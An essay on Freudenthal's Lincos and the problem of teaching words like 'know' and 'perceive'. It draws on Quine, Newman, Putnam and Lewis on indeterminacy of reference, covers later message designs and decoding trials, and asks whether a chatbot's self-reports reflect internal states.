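Some mental activities are easy to show because the characters can perform them aloud. To show counting, the transmitter sends a row of dots while Ha says the numerals, and Hb then says that Ha has counted. Calculating and searching work the same way. Knowing cannot be performed aloud, and Freudenthal called it a much more difficult term.

Freudenthal introduces the word for knowing as *Sci*. In the texts that Latronico describes, one character asks a question, another gives the full and correct answer, and the questioner announces that from now on he knows it. Variations on this scene suggest that a character can learn something only by hearing it from someone, and can prove he knows it only by repeating it. At this stage *Sci* amounts to "has been told the answer to". If the receiver also assumes that the character Ha remains the same individual over time,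 it can then read *Sci* as "could answer the question in future", and from there as "knows".

Latronico expresses the starting point as a rule, in which *Q* stands for any question:

```
Ha Sci Q  ⇒  ∃x (x Inq Ha. Q)
```

Under this rule, if Ha knows the answer to *Q*, then someone told Ha the answer. Freudenthal treats the rule as true by definition, so it makes no sense to ask whether the person who gave the answer knew it beforehand.

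In Freudenthal's magazine article, Ha asks how much 2 + 2 is, Hb answers "4", and Ha states that Hb knows. Nobody in the scene has told Hb the answer, and he could have worked it out himself, so a receiver who had seen this example would probably not adopt such a strict form of the rule. Freudenthal thought the example insufficient and added a less direct one, in which Ha remarks that Hb knows what Ha has asked.

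### Perceiving as knowing without having been told

The word for "perceive" is *Ani*, from the Latin *animadverto*, "I notice". The scene that introduces it starts with a noise, which the receiver can hear for itself. This version shortens some of the Lincos:

| Lincos | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t*₁ [noise] *t*₂ | A noise occurs between two clock readings |
| Ha Inq Hb. ?*x* *t*₁ *t*₂ Fit *x* | Ha asks what happened in that interval |
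| Hb Inq Ha. Fit [noise] | Hb reproduces the noise |
| Ha Inq Hb. Ver | Ha confirms that this is true |
| Ha Inq Hb. Utr ∃*y* (*y* Inq Hb. Fit [noise]) | Ha asks whether anyone has told Hb about it since |
| Hb Inq Ha. Fal | Hb denies it |
| Ha Inq Hb. Utr Hb Sci | Ha asks whether Hb knew all the same |
| Hb Inq Ha. Ver | Hb confirms that he did |
| Ha Inq Hb. Cur | Ha asks why |
| Hb Inq Ha. Qia Hb Ani [noise] | Hb replies that he perceived the noise |

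By the rule for *Sci*, Hb is contradicting himself, because he claims to know something that nobody told him. Latronico sets out the reasoning that Freudenthal needs from the receiver, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Given what *Sci* means so far, Hb's claim is false by definition.
2. *Ani* might therefore mean "has made a self-contradictory statement about".
3. Lincos can already express that, however, and the sender has been economical and clear until now.
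4. The sender therefore probably wants *Ani* to express something new.
5. The sender knows Lincos and the receiver is still learning it, so the receiver has probably misunderstood *Sci*.
6. The receiver should revise the rule to make room for the new word.

The revised rule, with *N* for the noise, is

```
Ha Sci N  ⇒  ∃x (x Inq Ha. N)  ∨  Ha Ani N
```

so that whoever knows about the noise either heard about it from someone or perceived it.

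A purely formal system would stop at the second step. It would reject Hb's claim as false and conclude that *Ani* means contradicting oneself, an inference Latronico considers fully valid on formal grounds. The receiver gets further only by asking what the sender is trying to do. Latronico compares this with W. V. Quine's account of how people revise a theory, sometimes giving up a central principle to make better sense of the whole. He also assumes that a computer would behave like the formal system, but language models now routinely reinterpret a sentence to fit what its writer probably meant.

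Even the revised rule shows only that perceiving is some way of knowing other than being told. Hb could also know about the noise because he made it himself, or because he worked out from earlier noises that one was due. Freudenthal admitted that the word "requires a broad context" and supplied more clues. One is that Hb knows about the event as soon as it happens. In other conversations, only one character perceives an event and then tells the rest, so the receiver learns that an event need not be perceptible to everyone.

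To understand why one character perceives an event that others miss, the receiver needs the general idea that an event can reach one individual and not another. Latronico argues that the receiver needs the idea of space, which Lincos does not introduce until the fourth chapter, because the character perceives the event thanks to where he is. This claims too much, because the others might be asleep or hard of hearing. In one of Freudenthal's texts, a character could not perceive an event because it happened too long ago, and another character concludes that the first is less than a certain number of seconds old.

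Later in the chapter, a new character called Ba appears. Ba can observe events and make unintelligible sounds but cannot speak or count. The other characters then classify Ba as "animal" and themselves as "human". With Ba, perceiving something no longer depends on being able to report it, and the receiver learns only from the other characters that Ba perceives anything.

### Wanting, promising and being obliged

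The remaining words for minds come from longer scenes. A character who refuses to answer a question says that he does not want to, and others announce what they want to do. Two characters promise each other something, and a third says that they are now obliged to do it. Freudenthal distinguishes what is allowed from what is polite. One may say "I want you to do this", but "May I ask you to do this?" is more polite. The characters also play games. In one, two players take turns choosing a number from one to ten and adding it to a running total, and whoever passes a hundred wins.

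Blum mentions a character who withholds information because he has promised to keep it secret, and a bet on solving a cubic equation. The winner refuses to reveal his method, so the loser refuses to pay until an arbiter settles the quarrel. By this point the characters can discuss their own mental lives. For example, Hc overhears a private remark and agrees to try to forget it, but doubts that he can.

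A receiver can observe nearly everything that makes up a promise. Someone who says the right words to the right person has promised, even if he privately intends to break his word, and the third character can announce the obligation on that basis alone. But conduct is only evidence of what someone wants. A character who says "I don't want to" may be hiding that he cannot, and if he never answers the question, the receiver cannot tell.

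### Freudenthal's reply to the formalists

Latronico complains, in part, that Freudenthal sets out to build a language from logic and then teaches it by breaking its rules. Freudenthal did this knowingly. Bassi quotes him as saying that Lincos is meant for "people who know what they say", and that it is no disadvantage if nobody can decide mechanically whether an expression is meaningful. For example, Lincos allows the phrase "the *x* such that 10 < *x* < 1", although no such number exists. Many logicians designed their notations to neutralize such phrases. Freudenthal thought people needed to be able to utter nonsense because they sometimes communicate through it.

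Freudenthal wrote in 1974 that the right degree of formalization depends on the communication problem, and that full formalization is an option "if nothing has to be communicated in the language". Bassi concludes that formalization and communication tend to exclude each other. Freudenthal resolved some ambiguities of ordinary words, for example by giving Lincos two words for "but". He deliberately kept others, and left the several senses of "why" together because he thought they might have "deep roots in human behavior". Bassi doubts that a language fitted so closely to one problem can also be a step towards the universal language Leibniz imagined.

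This reply answers the charge of inconsistency well enough. Teachers often give a simple rule and amend it later, as when children learn that they cannot take 5 from 3 and then meet negative numbers. But the reply does not answer Latronico's other objection, that the receiver must already have the concepts. If anything, it strengthens that objection, because the less the rules of a language settle, the more the listener has to guess what the speaker intends.

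### Freudenthal's own trials

Blum called the behaviour chapter the longest, most difficult and most interesting in the book, and thought its lessons were "the major hurdle" for anyone learning Lincos. He proposed his experiments with people to find out whether learners could get past it. He also expected the results to be useful for teaching foreign languages and designing programming languages.

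Freudenthal had already tried something similar. When Lederberg asked how anyone could prove an interpretation of a lost language correct, Freudenthal (1970) replied that he had often given conference audiences Lincos texts to decipher and had "always succeeded". (His reply shows that Lederberg's letter dates from 1970, not 1976.) He conceded that this was not a well-controlled experiment but was convinced that Lincos would pass a serious one. He also thought Etruscan a poor comparison, because the surviving texts deal with an unfamiliar religion and were not written for strangers to decipher.

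These trials are weak evidence about the behaviour chapter. Freudenthal did not record which texts he used, and his audiences may have deciphered mostly arithmetic. Even if they read the dialogues, they already knew from experience about answering questions and being scolded for interrupting. Their success would show that the dialogues are clear to people who already have the concepts, which Latronico does not deny.

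### What correct use leaves open

In the same letter, Lederberg also wondered whether one could simply transmit the English text of Freudenthal's book and trust any reasonably skilled and diligent civilization to work out what it meant. Language models learned English in much this way, but from vastly more text, with far more questions, corrections and promises than Freudenthal could have included in Lincos. It is therefore not surprising that they use "know" and "notice" much as people do.

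We can check some of these uses against Freudenthal's dialogues. A chatbot knows the answer to a question, in the sense of *Sci*, if it has been given the answer and can repeat it. When it interrupts a task to say "I noticed something odd", an engineer can check whether the odd thing was there and whether anyone had already pointed it out, as Ha asks whether anyone told Hb about the noise. If nobody had, the report fits the pattern for *Ani*.

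The same distinction applies to statements a model makes about itself. A trained answer such as "a transformer-based language model" fits *Sci* but gives no reason to apply *Ani*. A report about a state that arose a moment ago is a better candidate for *Ani*, because no training text can have described that occurrence, although the model might still guess it from what people usually say. Lindsey's injection experiments resemble Freudenthal's scene. The researcher produces the "noise" inside the network and then asks the model about it.

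A report can fit the pattern for *Ani*, however, even if little is happening inside whatever produces it. A smoke alarm detects events that nobody has told it about and responds with unintelligible sounds, and the receiver learns little more than that about Ba. The dialogues could not require more, because their characters have no inner lives. Freudenthal described them as "nothing but vague shadows", because they did not yet have bodies or a space to move in. Freudenthal wrote the line in which Hb claims to have perceived the noise, and no Hb heard it, so a receiver who credits Hb with an experience is drawing on its own experience.

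Children also learn "know" and "see" from what people say and do, and they reasonably assume that other people have inner lives like their own. A chatbot's correct use of such words doesn't show whether they report anything about its internal state, let alone whether it has an inner life. Two chatbots could use "I am unsure" correctly in every case a teacher had tried, one by drawing on an internal state that tracks its likely errors and the other by imitating where people hedge.

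## Why shared structure does not settle what words refer to

Several philosophers have argued that two speakers could agree about the truth of every sentence in a language, including those nobody will ever utter, and still use its words to refer to different things. If that is right, no lesson made up only of sentences can settle what its words refer to, however long it is. Trying more cases might then fail to tell the two chatbots apart, because there might be no case in which one would call itself unsure and the other would not.

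According to Latronico, Freudenthal thought the main weakness of the logicians' languages was that they explained words only through other words. This leaves open every interpretation that preserves the connections between the words. Freudenthal meant numbers and durations to tie Lincos to the world. Latronico describes the result as a pyramid, in which these two direct links support an increasingly intricate set of definitions. If the two links were enough to define everything else, the language would have only one interpretation.

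### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object*, published the same year as *Lincos*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". He then asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether the speaker agrees. To learn which reply means "yes", he can repeat the speaker's own remarks and see which reply he usually gets. Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" exactly when the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?".

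Quine accepts that the two sentences then match, but their terms may not. The word "gavagai" could apply to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Nobody can point to a rabbit without also pointing to a part and a stage of it.

The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. The answer should be "yes" if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and "no" if it means "rabbit part". But he has to ask in the local language, and the word he takes to mean "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as". Speakers would then answer "yes" even if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part". Quine concludes that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other.

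When a chatbot says "I am unsure", the word "I" poses a similar problem. It could refer to the trained network, one run of that network, or the character the network plays. In an ordinary conversation all three are present together, like the rabbit and its parts. Asking the chatbot whether it is the same "I" that answered yesterday does not settle the question, because "same" could mean the same network, the same run, or the same character.

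Quine allows two exceptions, and both favour Lincos. The more directly a sentence depends on what speakers are sensing at the time, the less its translations can differ. Logical words can also be translated fairly reliably. If adding a word to a short sentence always turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa, that word expresses negation, and there is nothing more to find out about its meaning.

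### Four people and one relation

The mathematician Max Newman had already made a more general point in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which examined Bertrand Russell's 1927 claim that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman explained that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The map and the group have the same structure, although dots are not people and lines are not acquaintance.

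Newman objected that Russell's claim leaves us knowing almost nothing. If a collection has the right number of members, we can always find a relation that gives it the structure we want, because we can just list the pairs that count as related. So saying that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure tells us only how many things the world contains.

One of Newman's examples, a society of four people who each know exactly two of the others, shows how this affects language. Anna knows Boris, Boris knows Clara, Clara knows David, and David knows Anna. Suppose a message describes them in unfamiliar words, with *ka*, *ke*, *ki* and *ko* as names and *zu* as the word for a mutual relation. The table gives two ways to read the message.

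| Sentence | Truth value | Pair on the first reading | Pair on the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ka zu ke | true | Anna, Boris | Boris, Anna |
| ke zu ki | true | Boris, Clara | Anna, Clara |
| ki zu ko | true | Clara, David | Clara, David |
| ko zu ka | true | David, Anna | David, Boris |
| ka zu ki | false | Anna, Clara | Boris, Clara |
| ke zu ko | false | Boris, David | Anna, David |

On the first reading, *zu* means "knows". On the second, *ka* and *ke* are swapped, and *zu* stands for a different relation that holds for only the first four pairs in the last column. This might be an ordinary relation, such as having played chess together.

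Longer sentences keep their truth values as well. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, which has not changed. "Everyone *zu* someone" also stays true, because the swap merely changes the order in which we go through the same four people. The general recipe works for any reshuffling *π* of the objects in any domain:

```
a name that referred to x now refers to π(x)
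zu now holds between π(x) and π(y) exactly when it held between x and y
```

There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the four people, and for each one there is some relation *zu* could stand for that makes the message true. A receiver who already knew that *zu* meant "knows" could rule out all but eight. The name *ka* could still belong to any of the four people and *ke* to either of that person's acquaintances, and those two choices would settle the other two names. If the message had described who was older than whom, and the receiver knew both the people's ages and the word for "older", only one assignment would remain. A receiver can therefore learn a great deal from structure once it knows what at least one relation is.

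Newman reached much the same conclusion about physics. He argued that we can know more about unperceived events than their number only if we directly understand some relation between them, such as closeness in space and time. Excluding relations that are mere lists of pairs as "fictitious" does not help, he argued, because once the objects have names, it is easy to find real relations that are just as arbitrary, such as having names from different alphabets. Ruling those out as unimportant would make importance a basic property of the world, which he thought absurd.

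Philosophers still disagree about how damaging Newman's objection is. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two versions of Russell's view. In the first, we know only that some relations with a given structure exist, which tells us only how many objects there are. In the second, we know the structure of the actual relations, which tells us a good deal more, though not which objects stand in them. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) goes further and argues that structural knowledge is informative and may be the most we can hope for. Such knowledge may be enough for a physicist, but a translator who knew how *ka* and *ke* were related would still need to know whom they named.

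### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam applied the same kind of reasoning to language as a whole. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives the simplest version, in which reshuffling the world's objects makes "cat" apply to something else, perhaps cherries. Putnam was arguing against philosophers who hold that even an ideal theory of the world could be false, and he did not accept that reference is so unsettled.

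Putnam also extended the example from the actual situation to all possible ones. When a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. When a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the two words apply to cats and mats. In every other situation, he assigns the words to things that make "a cat\* is on a mat\*" false. The starred sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible situations as "a cat is on a mat", so asking about imaginary cases would not reveal which of the two a speaker meant.

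Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, explains when definitions work. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. If he suspects a couple, he can introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together by describing what each did and how they are related. This succeeds because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to something. A problem arises when someone tries to introduce a theory's whole vocabulary at once, as referring to whatever makes the theory true, because almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true on some reading. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating this argument.

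### What the anchors hold in place

Lincos falls between these two cases, because it starts with very few words that already refer to something. However a receiver interprets the broadcast, it can count four pulses and time a three-second dash. Any reshuffling of what the words refer to that fits the broadcast must therefore leave numbers and durations unchanged, along with any noise the transmitter produces between two clock readings. The metre, which Freudenthal ties to hydrogen, is nearly as secure.

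Lincos ties its words for behaviour much less firmly to their meanings. If *Inq* is read as "hears from" instead of "says", every number, clock time and noise stays the same, but the characters are doing different things. More arithmetic would not rule out this reading.

An anchor also covers only the cases that the sender presents. A later essay with the same title as Lewis's, *Putnam's Paradox*, makes this point about "water". If people only ever utter finitely many sentences that classify something as water or not water, a reading could satisfy them all and still classify the remaining things in an infinite world in any way. The "quus" example raises the same difficulty for sums.

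Shared structure comes closer to settling what words refer to in arithmetic than in most subjects, though it does not settle it completely. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that the postulates we now call Peano's describe a single structure, which logicians express by calling the theory categorical. The proof relies on the postulate of induction, which says that any set containing zero, and containing the next number after each of its members, contains every number. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form such a set, so there can be no others.

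This result needs second-order logic, in which one can speak about all sets of numbers. First-order logic speaks only about the numbers themselves, and there the theory is no longer categorical. To see why, take every true first-order sentence of arithmetic and add a new name, *c*, with an endless list of claims:

*c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2, ...

Any finite selection from this list is true if *c* is a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite selection from a set of first-order sentences can be true, all of them can be true together. So there is a system of "numbers" in which *c* is larger than every ordinary number and every true sentence of first-order arithmetic still holds. A receiver who had this non-standard system in mind would agree with Freudenthal about all those arithmetic sentences.

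Freudenthal introduces sets, so he could state the stronger postulate. But it excludes non-standard numbers only if the receiver takes "all sets" to mean literally all of them. A receiver who has a narrower collection in mind can accept the postulate and still include non-standard numbers. The proof therefore depends on *Agg*, the Lincos word for "set", which has one of the weakest lessons in the book.

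Even Dedekind's theorem establishes only the structure of the numbers, since the even numbers also satisfy the postulates if "next" means "plus two". Lincos rules out that reading by pairing the word for one with a single pulse. Non-standard numbers lie beyond anything anyone could count to, so a receiver who believed in them would still get every sum right. No task comparable to arithmetic shows that a misreading of "know" is harmless.

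### Four ways to narrow the choice

Many philosophers think a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because encounters with cats led people to use the word. Putnam replied that this causal theory is "just more theory", so we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. Lewis thinks this misunderstands the proposal, which requires that a word actually stand in the causal relation to what it names, not just that a sentence about causes come out true.

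Lewis seems right about this, but his answer explains how words can have definite referents, not how a listener discovers them. He discusses Putnam's example of a brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to part of the computer program. Someone who had only the brain's sentences would think "Vienna" referred to the city.

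Causal contact is the most promising of the four suggestions for AI self-descriptions, because researchers can investigate what makes a model produce a word. But a model's use of the word "unsure" may depend on an internal state, the wording of the question and millions of human sentences in the training text, and causation alone does not determine which of these the word refers to.

Lewis prefers a different constraint, which he takes from the philosopher G. H. Merrill. A good interpretation takes words to refer to more natural things and classes where possible. Natural things and classes reflect real similarities in nature, while others are arbitrary collections, such as Lewis's example of an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe. Words can still refer to such an object, as his own sentence does. Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree. The basic properties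 of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most natural, and others are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to physics.

This is close to what Newman dismissed as absurd, and Lewis accepts it openly. He thinks anyone who believes in a world independent of our theories should also believe it has natural divisions. His proposal rules out reading "cat" as referring to cherries. It does less to settle whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their stages or parts, since Lewis concedes in a footnote that these seem hardly less natural than rabbits. Words for states of mind are harder still, because the chain of definitions from physics to "unsure" would be very long, and it might pass through brains for people and through something quite different for a language model.

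Another suggestion is to interpret speakers as mostly right. Donald Davidson made this principle of charity central to what he called radical interpretation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces back to Quine's linguist. Quine had offered a modest version of the principle, in which a translation that makes someone sound very silly is more likely to be at fault than the person. A Lincos receiver relies on this whenever it rejects a reading because no sensible sender would have meant it.

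Charity, however, cannot settle which of the two readings of *ka* and *ke* is right, because both make exactly the same sentences true. To choose between them, an interpreter must also consider what the speaker would find worth saying, which requires knowing something about the speaker. Charity is also risky when applied to an AI system's account of itself, because an interpreter who always chose the meaning that made the system's reports true could never discover that one was false. Lewis jokes about a theorist in this position, who dismisses every counterexample because he intended his theory to have none.

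Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the most optimistic answer in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), which argues that different minds will arrive at the same simple ideas because those ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine all possible computing machines, beginning with those that had the fewest rules. Many of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or repeated themselves forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept adding one symbol to a string, which is a rudimentary form of counting.

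Minsky found arithmetic equally rigid. If we declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0 and 4 + 5 must equal 3, which makes numbers useless for keeping track of things. If we try to leave out the number 4, we only rename the other numbers. He reasons the same way about the worry that one person's "green" might be another's "blue". He argues that one of the two meanings will almost certainly be far more complicated, and that both people will have learned the simpler one.

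Minsky's principle gives a good reason to expect "plus" and not "quus", which needs an extra clause. It doesn't help choose among the eight readings that remain when *zu* means "knows", since they are all equally simple. Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak", and his few thousand tiny machines provide evidence about counting but not about doubt. His intuition was that the principle would support Lincos as far as its social scenes. But he warns that people are poor judges of which ideas are simple, because much of what feels easy, such as standing on two feet, depends on complicated machinery in the brain. He expects the principle to fail at some point as ideas become more complicated, but doesn't say where.

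### Names for concepts the receiver already has

Latronico objects that Lincos only names concepts the receiver already has, and he calls the language "a mere vocabulary". His objection would stand even if one of these suggestions worked.

His clearest example is space. At the start of the fourth chapter, the characters' messages to each other begin to arrive late, and they wonder why. Freudenthal then gives each character a position, at first a number on a line, and makes the delay proportional to the distance between positions. Latronico points out that the same description would fit any ordered series of positions, whether or not they were places. The description works because a receiver who already thinks in terms of space will recognize what the sender must be talking about. He calls this a translation without a shared language.

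Freudenthal described some of his lessons in similar terms. To explain the unit of mass, he would send Newton's law of gravitation and let the receiver compare it with the law of "his own Newton". Shells and Pebbles takes from Lentink a contrast between such receivers and schoolchildren, which supports the same view. The article also quotes Brouwer's 1905 remark: "Only an understanding that already exists, can be accompanied by language."

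Latronico's conclusion goes too far as a general claim about Lincos. Lincos can teach new concepts that a receiver can build from old ones. For example, a receiver who could divide but had never thought about prime numbers could learn what they are from Freudenthal's lesson, because "divisible only by 1 and itself" combines ideas it already has. Latronico's conclusion holds for concepts that the receiver could not build this way, and he makes a reasonable case that space is one of them.

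A receiver that lacks the concept being taught faces a worse problem than underdetermination. A receiver that cannot decide between "plus" and "quus" has the right answer among its options, and further examples or a better anchor can help it choose. Suppose instead that a receiver has no concept of a rule of conduct and can think of only three meanings for *Mal*: "false", "unfinished" and "displeasing to Ha". Further dialogues might rule out all three, and the receiver would at least discover that it had not understood. But if "displeasing to Ha" fit every scene, each new lesson would make the receiver more confident in the wrong meaning.

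Latronico adds that the receiver must not have basic categories unknown to Freudenthal, who could not rule out readings he could not imagine. Both conditions matter for AI systems, because the person and the machine take turns as receiver. A model learning a word from a person might group the examples by a feature that no human teacher would think to vary. When the model describes itself, the person might lack the concept, a possibility that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take seriously. They would probably choose the nearest English word, perhaps "unsure", and every report that happened to fit it would seem to confirm the choice.

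## Checking that a word was understood as intended

A receiver of Lincos might take *Inq* to mean "hears from" and read all of Freudenthal's third chapter that way. It might notice that something was wrong, or it might find an interpretation that made sense and carry on. Freudenthal had no way to receive replies, so he could only add examples and hope that one would expose the mistake.

Some later designers tried to give the receiver better ways to check its understanding. Others gave up the one-way broadcast and asked what two parties with no common language could achieve by talking to each other.

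### Messages that run and messages that prove

Paul Fitzpatrick came across Freudenthal's book in a library and admired its conversations about mathematics. According to CosmicOS's *Reboot* (2014), he wondered what conversations about programs could convey. He created CosmicOS, a message in a small programming language. The message starts with counting and logic, then teaches the receiver to run programs. In CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, he describes simulations as a way to talk by analogy about the things they model. For instance, a lesson on logic circuits includes a simulator, so the receiver can try circuits that the sender never showed.

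CosmicOS introduces its basic operations by example, as Lincos does, but it gives most later words a definition as well. The documentation of CosmicOS uses a word for squaring as an illustration:

```
@ square | ? x | * $x $x;
= 100 | square 10;
```

The first line defines *square* as the function that multiplies any *x* by itself, and the second states that the square of 10 is 100. Fitzpatrick wrote the message so that every statement comes out true when the receiver evaluates it. A receiver that has mistaken the multiplication sign for addition will get 20 instead of 100 and know that something is wrong. The definition also covers every number at once, which Freudenthal's quasi-general definitions could not do.

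However, the definition is only as reliable as the receiver's understanding of the multiplication sign, which it learned from examples. Some misreadings also leave statements true, so a receiver that read "=" as "is at most" would find nothing wrong with the second line. Simulations have a similar weakness. In one, a small adventure game, the player moves from room to room. A receiver could run it perfectly without realizing that the rooms are places, just as it could take Freudenthal's positions on a line for some other ordered series.

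Alexander Ollongren of Leiden University designed a different language that he also called Lincos. It uses constructive logic, in which asserting a proposition means producing a proof of it. In *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI*, Ollongren and Vakoch (2004) write *x* : *A* ∧ *B* to state that *x* is a proof of "*A* and *B*". From *x* they construct a proof of *A* and another of *B*, and the receiver can check each construction mechanically. These constructions explain the language's word for "and" without referring to anything outside the language. In *Large-size message construction for ETI, Validation of Lingua Cosmica*, Ollongren (2012) compares such arguments with proofs in Coq, an established program for checking proofs, and finds that he can translate them in both directions.

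These checks cover only the reasoning. Every proof would still be valid whatever *A* and *B* were about, much as every sentence about the four acquaintances stayed true when *ka* and *ke* changed places. Ollongren and Vakoch concede that humans and extraterrestrials have no obvious shared examples to draw on.

Their paper also contains a mistake that shows the problem with having no reply channel. As printed, the rule for introducing "and" gives a proof of "*X* and *Y*" for any two propositions, whether or not either holds. A receiver that followed it literally could prove anything. Human readers will easily correct the rule because they already know what "and" means, but an extraterrestrial would need to ask.

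### Reaching a goal without a common language

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), the computer scientists Juba and Sudan complain that Freudenthal never stated his assumptions precisely. Without precise assumptions, nobody can prove that Lincos works or calculate how many examples a lesson needs. Juba and Sudan replace his problem with one they can solve mathematically.

In Juba and Sudan's version, Bob is a computer with limited time who wants answers to yes-or-no questions that are too hard for him. Alice can answer them, but he doesn't know her language. Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful if some efficient strategy would get the right answers out of her, whatever the two have already said to each other. They prove that a single strategy lets Bob succeed with every helpful Alice. The theorem covers PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate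 amount of memory and unlimited time.

Bob lists every possible way of interpreting Alice and tries them in turn. Under each interpretation, he asks for an answer, then asks follow-up questions whose answers will almost never be consistent unless the first one was true. A wrong interpretation produces nonsense, which fails this check, so Bob moves on and eventually reaches one that works.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the result to goals of any kind, as long as Bob can sense whether he is making progress. For example, a computer can find the format a printer accepts by trying them all, if it can detect what the printer has printed. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* sets two requirements for the signal Bob relies on. It must be safe, meaning that it reports success only when Bob has reached the goal, and viable, meaning that some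 strategy can trigger it. Safety alone isn't enough, because a signal that never reports success is safe but useless. For a task with a definite end, Bob needs a signal that meets both requirements.

The sender of Lincos gets no feedback on whether a word was understood as intended. The receiver can check some words, for example by comparing the length it takes "metre" to mean with the light from hydrogen, but it has no similar check for *Mal*.

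Bob's strategy is also extremely slow. Suppose each possible Alice ignores every message that does not begin with her own password of *k* binary digits. Bob may have to try 2ᵏ passwords, which is about a million for 20 digits and about 10³⁰ for 100. Juba and Sudan prove that no strategy can avoid this sort of delay if Alice's language could be anything, assuming that the hardest PSPACE problems have no fast solution. Bob can do better only if he knows something about Alice in advance. In Lincos, Freudenthal supplies such knowledge by assuming that the receiver is humanlike.

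Even when Bob succeeds, he may not have learned what Alice means. Juba and Sudan imagine two speakers who have swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise". If nothing in their conversation reveals the swap, it makes perfect sense to both, and the theory has to count it as a success. Juba acknowledges that the theory sidesteps meaning in the linguist's sense, and he cites Quine's argument about translation as a reason not to expect more. Similarly, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that artificial agents trained together can solve a task almost perfectly while communicating in ways that people find counterintuitive.

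An engineer could use a model's "I am unsure" to decide which answers to double-check, and judge whether this works by counting the errors it catches. If the model produces "unsure" whenever a question is long, and long questions happen to be harder, this method will catch many errors but miss those in answers to short, hard questions.

### People who decoded messages

At least one trial has tested a message in Freudenthal's style on a person. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes how Michael Busch encoded about 75,000 bits of mathematics, physics and astronomy, and Rachel Reddick tried to decode them without a key. Busch removed the first 10 to 20 per cent of the message and about 2 per cent of the rest, to imitate a receiver that tunes in late and sometimes loses the signal. Cordella and Cappelli were therefore not quite the first to test a protocol of this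 kind.

Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper. She noticed that two strings of digits were far more common than the others and occurred almost equally often. She correctly took them for opening and closing brackets. She then found statements with the same number on both sides of an unknown sign, and others with different numbers on either side of a second sign. From these she worked out the signs for "equals" and "does not equal". After about twelve hours she had correctly decoded the message, including its descriptions of the Sun, the planets and the Earth's atmosphere. She found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Five undergraduates each spent up to an hour on the same message. Three found the brackets, and two of them also worked out the signs for "equals" and "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers.

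The decoded text that Busch and Reddick published also shows how repetition helps a receiver. It gives the constant *e* as 2.78183, when the correct value is 2.71828. But it also gives *e*² as 7.38906, whose square root is 2.71828, so a careful reader could find and correct the error without asking the sender.

Reddick had studied much the same physics as Busch. She recognized the chemical formula for water and used it as a shortcut, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. The message also had no characters and no words for saying, knowing or approving. The trial therefore supports Blum's optimism about the mathematics but does not test the chapter that worried him.

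*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a larger trial that relied more on pictures. Heller posted almost two million binary digits online and asked six questions about their content, such as the height and lifespan of the imaginary senders. He received over 300 replies, of which 66 had the right answers, about half of them worked out without help from online discussions. Heller describes his message as much simpler than Lincos and thinks a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, where no two technological civilizations have developed independently.

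Heller recounts an earlier test in which the astronomer Frank Drake sent a coded picture to nine colleagues. Only one, Bernard Oliver, replied, with a string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. The joke proved that Oliver had recognized Drake's message as a picture, but not that he knew what the picture showed. Similarly, ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a father and daughter decoded an artist's simulated alien message and found moving shapes that suggested cells, but the message's meaning had not been established.

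### Two vocabularies for 32 scenes

Cordella and Cappelli wanted to measure how often the kangaroo effect, the unnoticed mistranslation of a word, occurs. For this they needed a world small enough to check completely. Each scene in it contains one to four identical shapes, which are triangles or circles, red or blue, and fast or still. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible scenes.

One vocabulary, which they call human, has separate words for shape, colour and motion, and none for number. The other, which they call alien, has no words for shape:

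| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ZUMU | red and fast |
| ZAKA | red and still |
| ZIBO | blue and fast |
| ZEFU | blue and still |
| TAK | an even number of objects |
| TIN | an odd number of objects |

The learner is a computer program that must work out what these six words mean by presenting scenes and noting how a speaker describes them. In most runs the speaker was another simple program, which applied the vocabulary perfectly. In ten runs the speaker was the language model GPT-4o-mini, with the vocabulary in its instructions, and the results were identical.

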